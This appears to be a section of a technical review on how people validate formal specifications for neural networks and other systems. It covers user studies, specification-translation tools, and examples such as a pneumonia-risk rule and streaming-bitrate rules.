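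In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgments of specifications by having them work through examples. The 55 participants had to decide whether a robot that obeyed the rules would always win ("valid") or could lose ("invalid"). One group only read the rules. Two other groups also had to draw three winning paths for the robot before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rules.

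The readers scored 62 per cent, and the two drawing groups scored 66 and 67 per cent. Drawing took about twice as long, but the differences in score were not significant. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so these results aren't directly comparable with the 45 per cent from the three-answer test.

The drawing task may have failed because three winning paths don't show that every path wins, whereas one losing path is enough to show that a specification is invalid. People who wrongly approved an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They could follow the rules but hadn't thought of a losing path.

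*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias among 86 Python programmers, who judged whether postconditions that a language model had written for short functions were correct. They recognised 74 per cent of the correct postconditions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident in both cases. Experience made no detectable difference.

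The hardest function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The faulty postcondition compares the result with a list that can still contain repeats. If the first list is 1, 1, 2 and the second is 1, 4, the function should return 1, but the postcondition requires 1, 1. Only 10 per cent of those who saw this postcondition noticed the fault.

At these rates, one reviewer only slightly lowers the share of wrong rules. If 20 of 100 generated rules are wrong, the reviewer approves about 59 of the 80 correct rules and 10 of the wrong ones, so the share of wrong rules falls from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent.

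Some evidence points the other way. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a tool that lets people write a formal query about an agent's behaviour and shows them video clips that match it. People without training in logic learned to read and write these queries, though some struggled with parts of the syntax. Their task was easier in one respect, because they had to describe a behaviour rather than foresee everything that a set of rules permits.

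None of these experiments used the kind of rule that verifiers prove about neural networks. A single rule with a range for each input and a list of allowed outputs is simpler than a nested temporal formula, so experts may read it more reliably. They may not do as well with thirty overlapping rules.

### Judging cases before reading the formula

The studies suggest that experts should judge concrete cases first and read the formula last. One way to organise this is as follows.

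1. The expert describes the requirement in words and says which outputs would be acceptable for a dozen typical inputs.
2. A program picks more cases close to the formula's limits, on both sides. The expert judges them without knowing what the formula requires.
3. The engineer compares the two sets of verdicts. Each disagreement means that the formula is wrong or that the expert has overlooked something.
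4. The expert reads the formula next to a few altered versions and picks the one that matches the requirement.

The second step follows Hurley and colleagues, who propose showing people edge cases that a program has found. The fourth follows a suggestion by Siu and colleagues, who expect people to approve a formula less readily if they have to choose between several. Nobody in these studies tested the whole procedure. An engineer can measure how well it works by including a few rules with known faults and counting how many the expert catches.

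For the temperature rule, useful cases would be a room exactly one degree above the setting, a room slightly less than one degree above it, and an output of exactly zero, which would expose the mistake of writing "y ≥ 0".

A description in words is not enough by itself. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people specified how to arrange objects, both directly in a formal language and by demonstrating arrangements. The two often differed, which the study attributes to mistakes in the direct specifications. Participants who used ordinary language often left out conditions that their demonstrations followed.

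Engineers who write formulas themselves also benefit from seeing examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a program that generates examples of behaviour that fit a formula so that the user can spot a gap and revise it. The paper's authors have backgrounds in logic and still found the program useful for their own formulas about dangerous traffic situations, though they report this as their experience, not as an experimental result.

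Properties specific to one network are hard for an expert to judge. Nobody can make sense of a list of 480 neuron states, so the expert can judge an activation pattern only by looking at pictures that produce it. Even this may not work for a rule proved over a box of embeddings, because a counterexample may not correspond to any picture.

### Formulas translated from plain language

A translation program could spare the expert from writing formulas. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) presents one for neural networks. The program takes a photograph and a requirement, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded", and processes them in five steps.

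1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the change ("occlude").
2. An object detector finds the beak in the photograph.
3. The user approves or rejects the location.
4. The program writes a formula that lets the pixels in that area change and requires the label to stay the same.
5. An ordinary verifier checks the formula.

The language models extracted the right object or change in 85 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and settings. The detector found the right area in at most 55 per cent of cases with any one setting. In 83 per cent of cases at least one setting succeeded, but somebody would have to look at the results to know which one.

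The approval step suits non-experts well, since anyone can see whether a box surrounds a beak. But the program writes the formula after this step, so the user approves the location and not the rule, and the rule can still be wrong. In the paper's credit network example, the requirement concerns applicants "younger than 50", but the suggested constraint is that age be at most 50, which adds everyone who is exactly 50. Elboher and colleagues claim high fidelity to what users intend, but they did not test the program with users.

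Translation into temporal logic is harder. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of its formulas were satisfiable, meaning some behaviour obeys them, but only 28 per cent were equivalent to the reference formulas. Satisfiability is easy to check automatically, but a satisfiable formula may not have the intended meaning.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) proposes a stricter automatic check. A language model writes the requirement separately in two formal languages, and the program accepts the result only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. This should catch many slips, because the same slip is less likely to occur in both languages, but it can't catch a misreading that both versions share. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a language model may silently choose one reading of an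 ambiguous requirement. The model could make the same choice in both versions.

Other tools explain the formula to the user. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has the language model match each part of the requirement to a part of the formula, and discusses drawing the formula as a timeline. There is reason for caution about such explanations, because Kaufman and colleagues found that plain-language comments did not improve programmers' accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of the postcondition led to lower accuracy than exact comments, and to more confidence than no comment.

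Matching the parts of a specification one by one may still work better than making a general comment about it. In a follow-up study, ten programmers thought aloud about five functions. For most of the easier postconditions, all ten compared individual clauses with the documentation. When programmers relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

User ratings are a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 trained students rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference ones, for helping them understand a program and for capturing what it was meant to do. Such ratings show that people like the specifications, but they are weak evidence of accuracy because the programmers were as confident in their incorrect judgements as in their correct ones.

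Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that validation is the main bottleneck because only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Only the user can say whether it matches what they meant, but whether they were right depends partly on facts about the world, which they can get wrong.

### Is the requirement itself right?

A rule can be clear and fit the data but still be dangerous. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case from the 1990s. Researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which assigned patients with asthma a lower risk of death.

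Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that it more than offset the added danger. A hospital that followed the rule that asthma lowers risk would have sent them home without that treatment.

The doctors caught the mistake in the rule by comparing it with what they already knew and asking why the two disagreed. More data of the same kind would only have strengthened the rule, and a verifier could still have proved that a network obeyed it. A neural network was the most accurate model in the study, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could read.

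Rules from older algorithms carry a similar risk. SpecTRA learns rules from the behavior of two streaming algorithms without capturing the reasons for that behavior. If both avoided a bitrate because of a limitation that no longer exists, the rule would still exclude that bitrate.

An expert should compare a new rule with existing ones from sources such as textbooks, safety standards and hand-written specifications. Agreement is mild evidence for the new rule. If the rules conflict, the expert should examine both, since either could be wrong and the new one may capture something that the old one missed.

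Civil aviation treats checking the requirements as a separate task from checking the system against them. ARP4754, an industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, defines validation as determining that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification as determining that the system meets them. Under the guideline, someone other than the author should review each requirement for the most safety-critical functions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning also separates the two tasks, with applicants validating the requirements for the learned component and verifying the trained model. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who holds that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them.

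Asking several experts helps if they answer separately. If three reviewers made mistakes independently at the programmers' rates, 87 per cent of the wrong postconditions would draw an objection from at least one of them, but so would 60 per cent of the correct ones. An objection should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection. A good way to settle it is to ask the objector for a specific input on which the rule gives the wrong result.

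In practice, people tend to miss the same faults. Only one programmer in ten noticed the problem with repeated elements, so three of them would have had about a 27 per cent chance of catching it. Reviewers with different training might miss fewer of the same faults. Hurley and colleagues suggest trying people who look for loopholes for a living, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. Confidence didn't predict accuracy in these studies, so the most confident reviewer shouldn't make the final decision.

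### Cases that the rules leave out

An expert who reads rules one at a time will rarely notice what is missing. The expert is more likely to find gaps by listing the important situations before seeing the rules, then checking which rules apply to each. For a video player, the list might include a nearly empty buffer, a sudden slowdown and a recovery after a slowdown.

It also helps to change one input in small steps and see what the rules allow. Chaudhary and colleagues list SpecTRA's 30 streaming rules in an appendix, so readers can try this. Suppose the last three downloads took 3.5, 4 and 6 seconds, most recent first, and only the amount of video in the buffer varies.

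| Video in the buffer | Bitrates that all applicable rules allow (kbps) |
|---|---|
| 4.5 seconds | 300, 750 |
| 5.7 seconds | 300, 750, 1200, 1850 |
| 7.0 seconds | 300, 750 |
| 8.0 seconds | 300, 750, 1200 |

A player with 5.7 seconds of buffered video may choose 1850 kbps, but one with 7 seconds may not go above 750. This makes no sense, because more buffered video gives the player more time before the picture freezes. The problem comes from several rules in combination. At 5.7 seconds, the two broadest rules apply, and they forbid only the two highest bitrates. At 7 seconds, three narrower rules also apply, and together they forbid 1200 and 1850 kbps as well.

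SpecTRA probably found no suitable cluster of recordings for these download times between 5.4 and 6.1 seconds of video, so it produced no narrow rule there. In such a gap, the rules permit a bitrate only because nothing in the recordings led SpecTRA to forbid it, so an engineer would be mistaken to read "allowed" as "safe".

The support figures would not have shown this, because the broadest rule covers all four cases. A rare situation can also matter most, yet it barely affects an average over recordings.

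Experts can also imagine a network that behaves as badly as possible while obeying every rule. If that behaviour is unacceptable, the specification needs another rule. One of Hurley and colleagues' participants did this with the robot, pretending that it was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. For the rules that compare two runs of Pensieve, the streaming network, the worst case is a player that always chooses the lowest bitrate.

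### Who judged the published specifications

Chaudhary and colleagues judged SpecTRA's rules themselves, using the older algorithms in place of experts. They chose the program's settings by how many of the algorithms' recorded decisions the rules applied to and how well the rules fit those decisions. Neither the paper nor its appendices mention a review of the rules by an outside streaming engineer. Such a review would take little time for 30 rules with four inputs each, and the table above suggests that it would find at least one problem.

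The paper is right that hand-written rules have the same weakness. It notes that the developers of NN4SysBench, a set of test problems for networks in computer systems, acknowledge that their specifications are subjective.

Mangal and colleagues derived the Con_spec predicates from photographs that people had annotated, so those people judged the photographs rather than the predicates. The researchers expect experts to supply predicates in practice, but the paper and its appendices do not report that any expert supplied or reviewed them.

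The test of the concept scores also needs someone to judge which predicates are sensible. When "text" did not outscore other concepts on trucks, a person could have looked at some of the pictures to see whether the score measured text poorly or the trucks had no text on them.

Other projects did involve specialists. Gopinath and colleagues report that domain experts validated some of the input boxes learned from the ACAS Xu network, and clinicians corrected the rules for checking medical reports. In both cases, the statements used terms from the experts' own field, such as distances, headings and diagnoses. For activation patterns, the research team itself looked at the pictures. These showed handwritten digits, which anyone can recognise, but judging a pattern for tumours would require a specialist.

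### Written behaviour rules for language models

Companies also publish rules for how their language models should behave, such as when to refuse a request. These rules are written in ordinary prose and are not formal specifications, so no verifier can prove that a model follows them, and someone has to judge each answer. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between competing values. They then had three language models judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's published rules. The judges agreed only moderately, and some of the disagreements came from different readings of the same passage. A program can calculate whether a given output satisfies a formal rule, so judges can't disagree about that in this way, but they can still disagree about whether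 the rule is a good one.
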